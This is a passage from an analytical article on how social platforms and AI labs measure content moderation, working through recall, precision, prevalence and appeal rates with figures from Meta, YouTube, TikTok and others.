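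Recall, unlike the proactive rate, is supposed to account for missed violations, but some of these figures probably don't. The last column below is an estimate, explained after the table, of how many of the items behind each company's figures were violations. It isn't in the companies' reports.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
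| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3% to 11% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave harmless content alone. When violations are rare, most decisions are of this kind, so accuracy can be close to 1 even if a system misses many violations. If 1,000 of a million posts are violations, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 harmless posts. With those 502 mistakes, its accuracy would be 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00. A system that never removed anything would make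 1,000 mistakes and score 99.9%, which also rounds to 1.00, so we can learn almost nothing about Facebook's classifiers from their accuracy.

**What the three figures imply together.** Accuracy is more useful in combination with the other two. If v is the share of the tested items that were violations, then:

1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The left side is the share of decisions that were wrong. Inside the square brackets, the first term covers missed violations and the second covers wrongful catches, both relative to the number of violations. The companies report everything except v, so the equation gives v. The ranges in the table allow for rounding. The method assumes that a company calculated all three figures from the same set of items and didn't average them across countries or languages, so the results only suggest what the company measured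 and can't replace its own definition.

On Facebook and Instagram, violations made up at most a percent or two of the tested items, roughly what a sample of ordinary content would contain. On Pinterest, X and TikTok, most of the tested items were violations. A sample of everything people post would not contain that many, so these three companies probably calculated recall from content that their systems, reviewers or users had already flagged. Like the proactive rate, recall calculated this way leaves out violations that nobody noticed.

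### TikTok's recall

The case is clearest for TikTok. The implied share of violations is 96%, but Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed only about 0.5% of the videos uploaded worldwide in that quarter. TikTok has also described its recall of 0.938 and precision of 0.976 in other words. According to Social Media Today, it said that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct.

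TikTok's reported recall is therefore most likely the share of the violations it acted on that software handled alone. Its worldwide figures include a similar share. In the last quarter of 2025, automated technology took down 152.6 million of the 175.3 million videos that TikTok removed, or 87%. TikTok's proactive rate for that quarter was 99.1%. Probably neither the 99.1% nor the 93.8% accounts for the videos TikTok missed, though someone could easily take them as two separate pieces of evidence that it misses little.

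Snapchat's figures are inconsistent. A precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 imply an accuracy of at least 0.88, even allowing for rounding, yet Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have averaged results from different countries or calculated the three figures from different data. Either way, its reported recall of 0.95 can't be relied on.

### Facebook's recall and its proactive rate

Facebook's 0.52 is probably closer to recall in the ordinary sense. Taken literally, it means that the company's systems caught 52 of every 100 violations in the EU. If those 52 include violations Meta removed after user reports, the classifiers' own recall would be lower.

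Meta publishes proactive rates separately for each policy area, so there is no overall Facebook rate for the second half of 2025 to compare with the recall of 0.52. The closest figure is the 92% for scam ads, but it covers all of 2025, isn't limited to the EU and concerns only one kind of violation. Both figures could be true even of the same content. With a recall of 0.52, the proactive rate would be 92% if user reports led to the removal of about one in eleven of the violations the classifiers missed, and 97% if they led to the removal of one in 30.

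The 0.52 isn't comparable with the 3% to 5% that Facebook employees estimated in 2021, so the difference doesn't show that detection has improved tenfold. The employees' estimate concerned hate speech, one of the hardest categories, and may have been a share of views. The 0.52 pools all the rules that the DSA figure covers, and large amounts of easily detected content could raise it. It also comes from the EU, where Facebook has to account for its performance in each official EU language, which don't include Hindi and Bengali, the languages in Haugen's complaint.

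Facebook's recall in the table is much lower than that of TikTok, X or Pinterest, possibly only because Facebook used a more demanding test. If regulators or journalists ranked platforms by these figures, they would reward the companies that left out their missed violations.

### YouTube's recall of 0.0015

A recall of 0.0015 means YouTube's automated systems caught three violations in every 2,000. Trujillo and colleagues contrast this with YouTube's near-perfect recall for ads but don't explain the difference. They also note that YouTube submitted ranges instead of averages in this part of its report, so the 0.0015 may be less exact than it looks.

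If YouTube's software really caught only 0.15% of violations, users would have to be posting an enormous amount of violating content. The company reported about 30 million own-initiative actions against user content in the EU during the half-year. If software alone made half of those decisions, and 86% of its decisions were correct, in line with the reported precision, it made about 13 million correct removals. For that to be 0.15% of all violations, users must have posted more than 8 billion violating items in six months. YouTube has about 479 million monthly users in the EU, so each would have posted 18 violations on average, although many people only use YouTube to watch videos.

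The figure much more likely reflects the definition used or a mistake in the calculation. Google, which owns YouTube, may have compared a narrow group of automated decisions with a much larger pool of violations, or it may have sampled only content that was still up after moderation. Almost every violation in such a sample would be one the system had missed, because those it caught would already have been removed, so even an excellent classifier would have a measured recall close to zero.

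The ads figure has the opposite problem. Its near-perfect recall of 0.9996 comes from a set of ads in which 59% appear to have been violations, so the set can't be a fair sample of all the ads on YouTube. No one can use either number to judge Google's classifiers until Google explains how it chose the items in both cases. Google could also correct the numbers, since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) lets companies publish updated reports to fix errors or reflect changes in method, if they mark each version clearly.

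## Does measuring prevalence solve the problem?

Measuring prevalence fixes the biggest omission in the proactive rate by counting violations the company missed. Reviewers label a sample of what people saw, whether or not the company acted on it. This is why Rosen called prevalence the most important measure when leaked documents cast doubt on Facebook's 97% proactive rate. But measured prevalence depends heavily on who labels the sample and what the rules say, and low prevalence doesn't prove that the classifier is good.

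### How companies estimate it

A company can estimate prevalence in four steps:

1. It draws a random sample of views, say 100,000 from one quarter.
2. Reviewers label the content behind each view as violating or harmless.
3. The company divides the number of violating views by the size of the sample. If 100 of the 100,000 views were of violating content, prevalence is 0.10%.
4. It adds an interval to allow for the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample, the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the estimated prevalence and n is the number of sampled views. Here it runs from 0.08% to 0.12%.

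The sample has to be large because violations are rare. With 10,000 views and 10 violations, the estimate would still be 0.10%, but the interval would run from 0.04% to 0.16%.

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes how the company measures prevalence. At least two people label every sampled item, and a third breaks any tie. The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, in multiple but not all languages. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%" for terrorist propaganda on Facebook in late 2021.

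YouTube publishes a similar measure, the violative view rate. Barnett (2021) reviewed it in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a study that Google paid for. YouTube sampled thousands of views a day, drawing more heavily from videos that a classifier rated as risky, and then weighted the results to represent all views. For the first quarter of 2021, this gave a rate of 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett judged the sampling sound but didn't assess how well the reviewers labelled the videos.

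### Why companies sample views

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* explains that content mostly does harm by being seen, so the sample gives more weight to widely seen posts.

Suppose a platform has 100 violating posts. One has a million views and the other 99 have 10 views each. Removing those 99 before anyone saw them would cut the number of violating posts by 99% but violating views by only 0.1%. A company that sampled posts would report a large improvement, although its users would see violating posts almost as often as before.

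Sampling views also captures several kinds of failure. People may see a violation because nobody detected or reported it, because the company was slow to find or review it, or because a reviewer wrongly left it up.

YouTube's violative view rate differs from Meta's prevalence mainly in scope. Meta gives a separate figure for each policy area it measures, while YouTube gives one figure for nearly all its rules together. YouTube's rate covers only videos, not the comments under them, and excludes spam and any livestream that doesn't later become an ordinary video.

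YouTube also publishes the share of removed videos that it took down before anyone watched them, which is easy to confuse with this figure. In the data YouTube displayed in March 2025, that share was 55% of about 9.5 million removed videos. Like the proactive rate, it is a share of removals, so it leaves out every violating video that stayed up.

It also counts every removed video equally. About 90% of them had 100 views or fewer, for a total of at most 114 million views. The 1.3% with more than 10,000 views had a total of at least 1.2 billion, over ten times as many.

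The share of removed videos that YouTube takes down before any views can fall even when violating videos account for a much smaller share of views. According to YouTube, the share removed before any views fell from 74.8% in the last quarter of 2017 to 64.7% in the last quarter of 2019. Over the same period, the violative view rate fell by about three-quarters, from between 0.63% and 0.72% to between 0.16% and 0.18%. By the end of 2024 it was below 0.1%.

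In *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, YouTube states that automated flagging detects 94% of "all violative content on YouTube". YouTube's enforcement reports count automated flags as a share of removed videos, so the 94% is almost certainly a share of removals too. If so, YouTube presented something close to a proactive rate as recall, the share of all violations detected, in the same post that introduced a better measure.

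### What prevalence adds and what it leaves out

Prevalence can show that people see more of one kind of violating content than another, even when its proactive rate is higher. Meta reported that in the last quarter of 2021, Facebook's proactive rate was 99.5% for violent and graphic content and 95.9% for hate speech. Violent and graphic content was still slightly more prevalent, at 0.03% to 0.04%, compared with 0.02% to 0.03% for hate speech.

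*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The paper reports that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on reports would have a poor estimate of how much violating content people were seeing.

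But a low prevalence doesn't show that a classifier works well. If 1% of views on one platform would be of violating content without moderation, and moderation prevents 95% of those views, prevalence is about 0.05%. On a second platform, users post so few violations that the figure would be only 0.06% without moderation. If moderation there prevents a sixth of the violating views, prevalence is also about 0.05%. Nobody could tell from the published figures that the first platform's moderation is far better.

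Changes in prevalence over time have the same problem. Prevalence falls if people post fewer violations, if the platform demotes them, or if users watch many more harmless videos. It can also rise even if the classifier gets no worse. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributed to real-world events. The rise on both apps fits that explanation, but a change in enforcement or labelling on both apps could produce the same result.

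Prevalence also counts every violating view equally, so a view of a crude insult counts as much as a view of a credible death threat. Meta's separate figures for policy areas help a little, but severity also varies a lot within an area. The third-party dataset *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists prevalence for only five of about 16 areas. In 2021, the areas without a figure included child sexual exploitation and spam.

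Average prevalence can also hide users who see violations constantly. Suppose a million users each view 1,000 items and prevalence is 0.05%, which makes 500,000 violating views. If these are spread as evenly as possible, half the users see one violation each. If they all fall on 1,000 users, each sees 500, half of what they view. Dobi and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by measuring the share of daily users who saw at least one violation, but they leave the details to future work. A platform would still need to count repeated exposure to find the worst-affected users.

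Counting views understates targeted abuse the most. A threatening comment that only the victim and two friends see adds three views to a total in the billions. A threat sent in a private message might add only one. Even if a company sampled all its private messages, despite the privacy problems, these threats would barely affect its overall prevalence.

### How labels change the result

On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta said prevalence only "appeared to increase" because the company had improved its reviewers' training and procedures during the quarter. If so, the change in labelling raised the figure by about half, without a comparable increase in what people saw.

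There are other cases like this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to more accurate labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the same explanation for a rise in nudity on Instagram and added that views of it hadn't increased. Meta may well be right each time, but if better-trained reviewers find more violations, the earlier figures were probably too low and can't usefully be compared with the later ones.

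YouTube states that its 95% interval leaves out mistakes by reviewers. A company can keep narrowing the interval by labelling more views, but if reviewers misread a rule, the estimate will still be wrong.

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this problem, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If reviewers catch a share r of the violations in the sample (their recall) and wrongly flag a share f of the harmless items (their false positive rate), then:

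measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

If 100 of the 100,000 views in the earlier sample are violating, reviewers with a recall of 90% find 90 of them. If they also wrongly flag 0.1% of the 99,900 harmless views, they add about 100 false positives. They then report about 190 violations, or 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate of 0.1%. The correction gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which is about 0.1%, matching the true rate.

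Even a tiny false positive rate can greatly inflate measured prevalence, because almost all views are harmless. In the example, wrongly flagging one harmless view in a thousand roughly doubles the measured figure, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. Dobi and colleagues therefore recheck the labels before trusting a sudden rise in measured prevalence. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards, but corrects it once the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

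The correction works only if the company knows f very accurately. Suppose its reviewers wrongly flag 10 of 10,000 test items known to be harmless. The estimate of f is then 0.1%, but with so few mistakes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Putting those two values into the formula gives a true prevalence from about 0.01% to 0.16%, even before allowing for sampling error.

Having several people label each item helps, but perhaps less than it seems. If each of Meta's reviewers wrongly flagged one harmless item in 100, and their mistakes were independent, the majority of three would wrongly flag about three in 10,000, or 0.03%. That is roughly equal to Facebook's published prevalence of hate speech in late 2021. The one-in-100 error rate is invented, and Meta's may be much lower. But reviewers work from the same guidelines, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

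In March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. At Pinterest, according to Dobi and colleagues, labelling with a large language model cut costs by more than a factor of ten, at a quality comparable to human review. This allows much larger samples, taken every day instead of a few times a year.

But changing who or what labels the sample can also make new prevalence figures hard to compare with earlier ones. In the first half of 2026, the measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in its enforcement. If Meta also introduced AI labelling in those figures, as it had said it would, the change in labelling could account for part of the fall. Meta could check this by having people and the AI label the same sample and publishing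 both results.

If similar models enforce policy and label the samples used to measure prevalence, they may share blind spots, and prevalence estimates would miss the failures they are supposed to reveal. Partly for this reason, Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models. It also sends a random subsample to human reviewers.

### Meta's cut in proactive enforcement

Meta's decision in January 2025 to rely more on user reports for less severe violations is the closest thing to a public experiment on what proactive enforcement achieves. Meta also raised its thresholds, switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, and began requiring several layers of review before some removals.

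If the old system had been preventing a lot of exposure, prevalence should have risen. In February, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) said the company had so far seen no meaningful effect. The first full quarter of data, published in May, showed that removals had fallen along with the proactive rate. Facebook had acted on less hateful content than in any quarter since 2018, according to Engadget. Spam removals had halved from 730 million, and fake account removals had fallen from 1.4 billion to 1 billion.

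Prevalence changed much less. For instance, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta concluded that it could make far fewer mistakes without exposing people to much more harmful content. That is plausible, because many of the posts it stopped removing may have been harmless, and many others would have had few views anyway.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook is harder to reconcile with this reading. The table combines figures and explanations from Meta's successive reports, including *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

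| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Last quarter before the new approach |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
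| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence had tripled in a year and a half. The new approach can't account for all of the increase, and better labelling may account for most of it. But Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its changes to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit the effect. The fall at the end of 2025 followed adjustments to proactive detection, which also suggests that proactive detection affects how much violent content people see. So the cut in enforcement probably increased exposure in at least this area, though nobody outside Meta can work out by how much.

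This experiment lacks a control group. Meta changed its enforcement, some of its rules and later its labelling, while world events changed what people posted. Meta could have learned much more by keeping the old thresholds for a random share of posts and comparing how many violating views each group received.

### When the rules change too

Also in January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. Those posts no longer count as violations, however many people see them, so SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, objected that prevalence before and after the change can't be compared.

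Loosening the rules could hide a large rise in hate speech. Suppose 300 of a million sampled views are of hate speech under the old rules, a prevalence of 0.03%. The new rules allow a third of this content. If hateful posting then rises by half, a sample of the same size would include 450 such views under the old rules but only 300 under the new ones. The company would truthfully report that prevalence was still 0.03%.

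This objection is strong for hate speech but much weaker for violent content, where measured prevalence went up. SMEX also argues that the prevalence estimates are too low because Meta's systems now look for fewer violations. This is less convincing, because reviewers label a sample of views whether or not the enforcement system flagged them, so switching off a classifier shouldn't by itself lower the estimate.

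YouTube had the opposite problem in early 2025, when it tightened its rules on online gambling and, by its own account, the violative view rate rose slightly as a result. Companies can deal with rule changes by labelling the same sample under both the old and the new rules. Dobi and colleagues describe something similar at Pinterest, which keeps each version of a policy and periodically relabels old samples so that the figures remain comparable. If Meta had published its 2025 prevalence under both sets of rules, SMEX's objection would have been easy to settle.

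### Asking users instead

A company can also ask people what happened to them. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later returned as a consultant to Instagram, told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 about an internal survey that asked Instagram users about their experiences over the previous seven days. About 13% of those under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances, and about a quarter reported a bad experience from seeing hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity.

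Part of the gap between these numbers and a prevalence of a few hundredths of a percent comes from a difference in units. Prevalence is a share of views, while the survey gives a share of people over a week. In late 2021, hate speech made up 0.02–0.03% of views on Instagram. If violations were evenly spread, a user who saw 1,000 items in a week would have had about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. A weekly survey figure of about one person in four could therefore be consistent with a prevalence of one view in 4,000.

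The rest of the gap comes from what each method counts. An unwanted advance may arrive in a private message and may not break any rule. If a stranger asks a 14-year-old where she lives, a reviewer might find the message harmless out of context, but the survey counts it if she found it unwelcome. Surveys that ask how often abuse happened also pick up cases where a few people suffer it repeatedly.

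Surveys have their own weaknesses. People misremember when something happened, those who had a bad week may be more likely to answer, and two users can disagree about whether the same remark was hostile. A company also can't fix its classifier just by learning that a quarter of users saw something upsetting, because some of it may have been news footage or a legitimate argument. A carefully labelled sample of views is better for judging whether a company enforces its written rules, but it makes more sense to ask users whether they are having bad experiences.

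A repeated survey would have been especially useful when Meta changed its rules in January 2025, because users' answers don't depend on what the rules allow. SMEX cites a 2025 report by GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, that described a noticeable increase in harmful content aimed at LGBTQ people after the change. GLAAD had campaigned against the new rules, so its report is weaker evidence than a repeated survey would have been, but it covers content that Meta's prevalence figures may no longer include.

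### What courts found in 2026

The choice of measure has also come up in court. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million in penalties against Meta in a child safety case. According to Digital Policy Alert, the state raised concerns in its complaint about Meta's use of prevalence to measure harmful content. Newsday reported that the jury considered whether specific safety statements by Mark Zuckerberg and two other executives had misled users. LAist described a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including what it knew about the amount of teen suicide content.

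In August, a judge in the same case found that Meta had created a public nuisance. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reported that the money would go to a fund for teenagers' mental health. Meta said it would appeal, according to Tech Policy Press (2026).

A separate case concerned what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy and moderation. In September, a Santa Fe jury found that the company had wilfully broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 43.9 million times by misleading users about their data, misinformation, hate speech and other matters (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported 26 wilful falsehoods. In October, the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

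The finding on hate speech comes closest to addressing published enforcement figures. But neither the 26 falsehoods nor the size of the penalty shows that Meta miscalculated its prevalence or proactive rate, or that the jury found either figure misleading. A correct figure can also mislead. If a company tells parents that only 0.05% of views are harmful, they could easily mistake that for their child's chance of seeing something harmful in a week, which may be hundreds of times higher.

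## How many of the automatic catches are mistakes?

Neither the proactive rate nor prevalence gets worse when a company removes harmless posts. A wrongful automatic removal counts as a proactive find, and prevalence covers only the violations that people still see. A company could therefore improve both figures by lowering its thresholds and removing anything doubtful, though this would also remove posts by users who had broken no rule. To tell whether a company is doing this, outsiders need to know its precision, the share of catches that were real violations.

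### Precision when violations are rare

Precision depends on the filter's recall (r), its false positive rate (f) and the share of items that are violations (p). Out of N items, N × p are violations, and the filter catches N × p × r of them. It also wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × f harmless items. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

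Suppose an AI lab screens requests to its chatbot for a rare harm. One request in 100,000 is a violation. The filter catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are violations, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 flags are correct, a precision of 0.94%.

The same filter would look excellent if violations were common:

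| Share of requests that are violations | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.94% |

A lab that tested this filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would measure a precision of 99.9%, then find after launch that more than 99 flags in 100 were wrong. Catching every violation would raise the filter's precision only to 0.99%. For half of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 105,000.

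*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* tested a keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter removed any comment containing one of ten words associated with toxicity. About 5.9% of the comments were toxic, and the filter had a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%. These figures imply that it removed about 1.5% of the harmless comments. On a site where only one comment in 1,000 was toxic, the same filter would have a precision of about 2%.

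Vendors' claims need the same check. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) covers voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse in messages and email. It cites a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software. According to the report, customers can set the classifier to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". By the formula above, both numbers can be true only if at least 9% of the scanned items are abuse material.

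In 2024, Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of those items. Even if it found all 26,000 real ones, only 0.27% of its flags would be correct. Microsoft may have missed a lot of material, but even if there were ten times as much, under 3% of the flags would be correct.

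Companies can scan at this scale because they mostly look for known images. They compare a digital fingerprint of each image, called a hash, with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as abuse material. The most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, has an estimated false positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion, so scanning 9.6 billion items should produce less than one false match. New images, grooming and dangerous requests to a chatbot have no confirmed hash to match, so companies have to find them with classifiers, which have much higher false positive rates.

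### Moving the threshold

Here is how precision and missed violations might change with the threshold for the same 10 million requests, with invented counts:

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 0.99 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 75% |

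As the threshold falls, the number of false positives added for each extra violation caught rises steeply. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 catches 30 more violations and adds 90 false positives, or three for each extra violation. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.50 catches only 15 more and adds 9,000 false positives, or 600 for each.

Whether that is worth it depends on the harm and on what happens to a flagged request. Refusing 600 students' chemistry questions may be acceptable if it stops one attempt to make a weapon. Banning 600 customers, or reporting them to the police, is much harder to justify. A lab can therefore use more than one threshold, sending doubtful requests to a second check and banning accounts only at very high scores. But at two minutes per flag, reviewing everything above 0.50 would take about 336 hours to confirm 95 violations.

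The lab also has to report recall and precision at the same threshold. If it quoted recall at a threshold of 0.50 and precision at a threshold of 0.99, its filter would seem to catch 95% of violations with 75% precision, which none of these settings achieves.

### Meta's two figures for its mistakes

Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025 because it thought it was making too many mistakes. It had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been wrong. That is hundreds of thousands of possible mistakes a day, not counting its actions against large spam attacks.

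Meta first published a measured precision, the share of removals that were correct, in December 2025. For the third quarter of that year, it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. For mid-2026, Meta reported 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that about one removal in 11 on Facebook and one in 12 or 13 on Instagram was a mistake.

These figures are good if they are accurate, but they're hard to compare with the December 2024 estimate, which left out large spam attacks. Meta mentions no such exclusion in its definition of precision. If the newer figures include spam that is easy to identify, they could be higher for that reason alone.

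Meta gives a second figure that sounds much better. Of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on the two apps in the third quarter of 2025, Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1%. Both figures can be true, because they are shares of different things:

share of all content wrongly removed = share of all content removed × (1 − precision)

Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and about a tenth of those removals were wrong. A tenth of 1% is 0.1%.

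Precision is the chance that a removal was right, so it's the figure that matters to someone whose post Meta has just removed. The 0.1% is closer to what someone wants to know before posting. If Meta wrongly removed a full 0.1% of posts, spread evenly, a person who posted 500 times a year would have a 39% chance of losing at least one harmless post. The true share is lower, though Meta didn't say by how much. With hundreds of billions of posts, even 0.01% would mean at least 20 million wrongful removals in a quarter.

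The 0.1% figure is also very easy to achieve. A company that deleted one post in every 2,000 at random would wrongly remove less than 0.1% of all content, even though nearly all of its removals would be mistakes. The figure is close to a false positive rate because almost all content is harmless. The filter in the rare-harm example had a false positive rate of 0.1% but a precision below 1%. Meta's precision is far higher because it removes many more violations for each mistake.

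Meta measures precision by having reviewers label a sample of the content it acted on (*Precision*, 2025). The resulting figure covers most of Meta's enforcement, including decisions by human reviewers, so it isn't the precision of the automatic catches alone. The precision figures Meta reports under the DSA are meant to cover automated decisions, and the figure for Facebook in the EU was 0.96.

Pooling spam with other violations can distort precision, as it distorts the proactive rate. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement with 60% precision. Overall precision would be about 94%, even though four in ten removals for violence and incitement were wrong.

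Meta knows about this problem. To estimate its total number of wrongful removals, it measures precision separately for each type of harm, multiplies the resulting error rate by the number of removals, and adds up the results, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). Where it has too few samples for a reliable figure, it uses the precision of a broader group. But on its *Cross-Policy Data* page, Meta publishes precision as an aggregate across policies. It could publish separate figures for the larger policy areas without labelling anything new.

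Quarterly averages can hide short failures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug caused the number of false positives to more than double for what Meta called "a very brief period". In its announcement, Meta did not say how long that period lasted or how many posts were affected.

Suppose Meta normally makes nine mistakes in every 100 removals, and the bug doubled that number for three days. Precision would have dropped from 91% to about 83% on those days, but the quarterly average would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points. The proactive rate would probably have gone up slightly, because the extra posts removed were harmless ones that few people would have reported.

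### Why appeals can't replace a labelled sample

Before Meta published its precision, outsiders had to rely mainly on appeals to learn about its mistakes. Max Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses appeals to examine Meta's enforcement against nudity and sexual activity. In late 2024, enforcement actions roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Total appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled.

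Davy concluded that at least some of the extra removals were unjustified. That seems right, but it's hard to say whether Meta's precision got worse. Suppose removals rose from 1,000 to 2,000, appeals stayed at 100, and successful appeals rose from 20 to 40. The share of appeals that succeeded would double from 20% to 40%, which suggests that precision fell sharply. But the share of removals reversed on appeal would stay at 2%, which suggests that precision didn't change. Readers could compare precision directly if Meta had labelled a random sample of its removals in each quarter and published the results.

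Appeals are an unreliable measure of mistaken removals because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those whose posts Meta removed. Some users don't know that they can appeal, don't care about the post or expect to lose. Others appeal even though they know they broke the rules. Davy points out that some people and groups are much more likely to appeal than others.

Error ratios depend heavily on how companies calculate them, as the European Commission's report on scanning for child abuse material shows. For 2024, Meta reported a ratio of 0.12%, dividing the roughly 1,800 items it had restored after appeals by the 1.5 million it had acted on. LinkedIn also based its ratio on appeals and reported 0%, with no appeals and no reversals. Google instead counted the automatic flags that its human reviewers didn't confirm, which were 10 out of 1,834, or about 0.5%. The social app Yubo did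 the same for new abuse images and grooming and got 13%. The companies also used different tools to look for different things, so the ratios can't be used to rank them.

Meta's numbers suggest that roughly 0.12% to 2.3% of its actions were mistakes. Users appealed against about 76,900 of its 1.5 million actions, or 5%, and won about 2.3% of those appeals, which is 0.12% of all actions. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 0.12% is the lowest the error rate could be, because it assumes that everybody with a valid complaint appealed. The overturn rate of 2.3% is probably the highest, since people who did nothing wrong should be more likely to appeal than people who did. The error rate could be higher still if people wrongly accused of sharing abuse images are reluctant to discuss it.

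Reviewers get some appeals wrong, though. Agarwal and colleagues warned that reviewers may misread a rule in the same way as the classifier. The user then loses the appeal, and the mistake is counted as a correct removal. The same caution applies to the appeal figures that AI labs such as Anthropic publish for banned accounts.

Labelling a random sample of removals avoids the bias that comes from counting only the mistakes people appeal, but the labellers may still misread content in the same way the classifier does. They should at least not know what the company decided, and some of them should come from outside it. Beyond that, the exercise takes little work. With a sample of 1,000 removals and a precision of 91%, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.8 points either way. Recall is much harder to estimate, because reviewers have to search for rare violations among everything the company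 left up.

In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall. They also recommended publishing reversal rates, but not as the only measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although according to Davy it already used them internally. Meta published its first precision figures six years later.

### Who bears the mistakes

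Meta's precision figures are global averages for each app, so they don't show whether some groups suffer more mistakes than others. The company samples content in multiple languages and says it is confident that the result is representative, but a representative average can still hide large differences. For example, if precision were 93% in the languages that made up 90% of removals and 73% in the rest, the average would be 91%, even though more than a quarter of removals in the second group would be mistakes.

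Even if precision were equal across languages, their speakers might not be treated equally. Suppose there are 100,000 harmless posts in each of two languages. In the first language, Meta removes 910 violations and 90 harmless posts. In the second, it removes 9,100 violations and 900 harmless posts. Precision is 91% in both, but a harmless post in the second language is ten times as likely to be removed. A company would have to publish both precision and the false positive rate for each language to show this difference.

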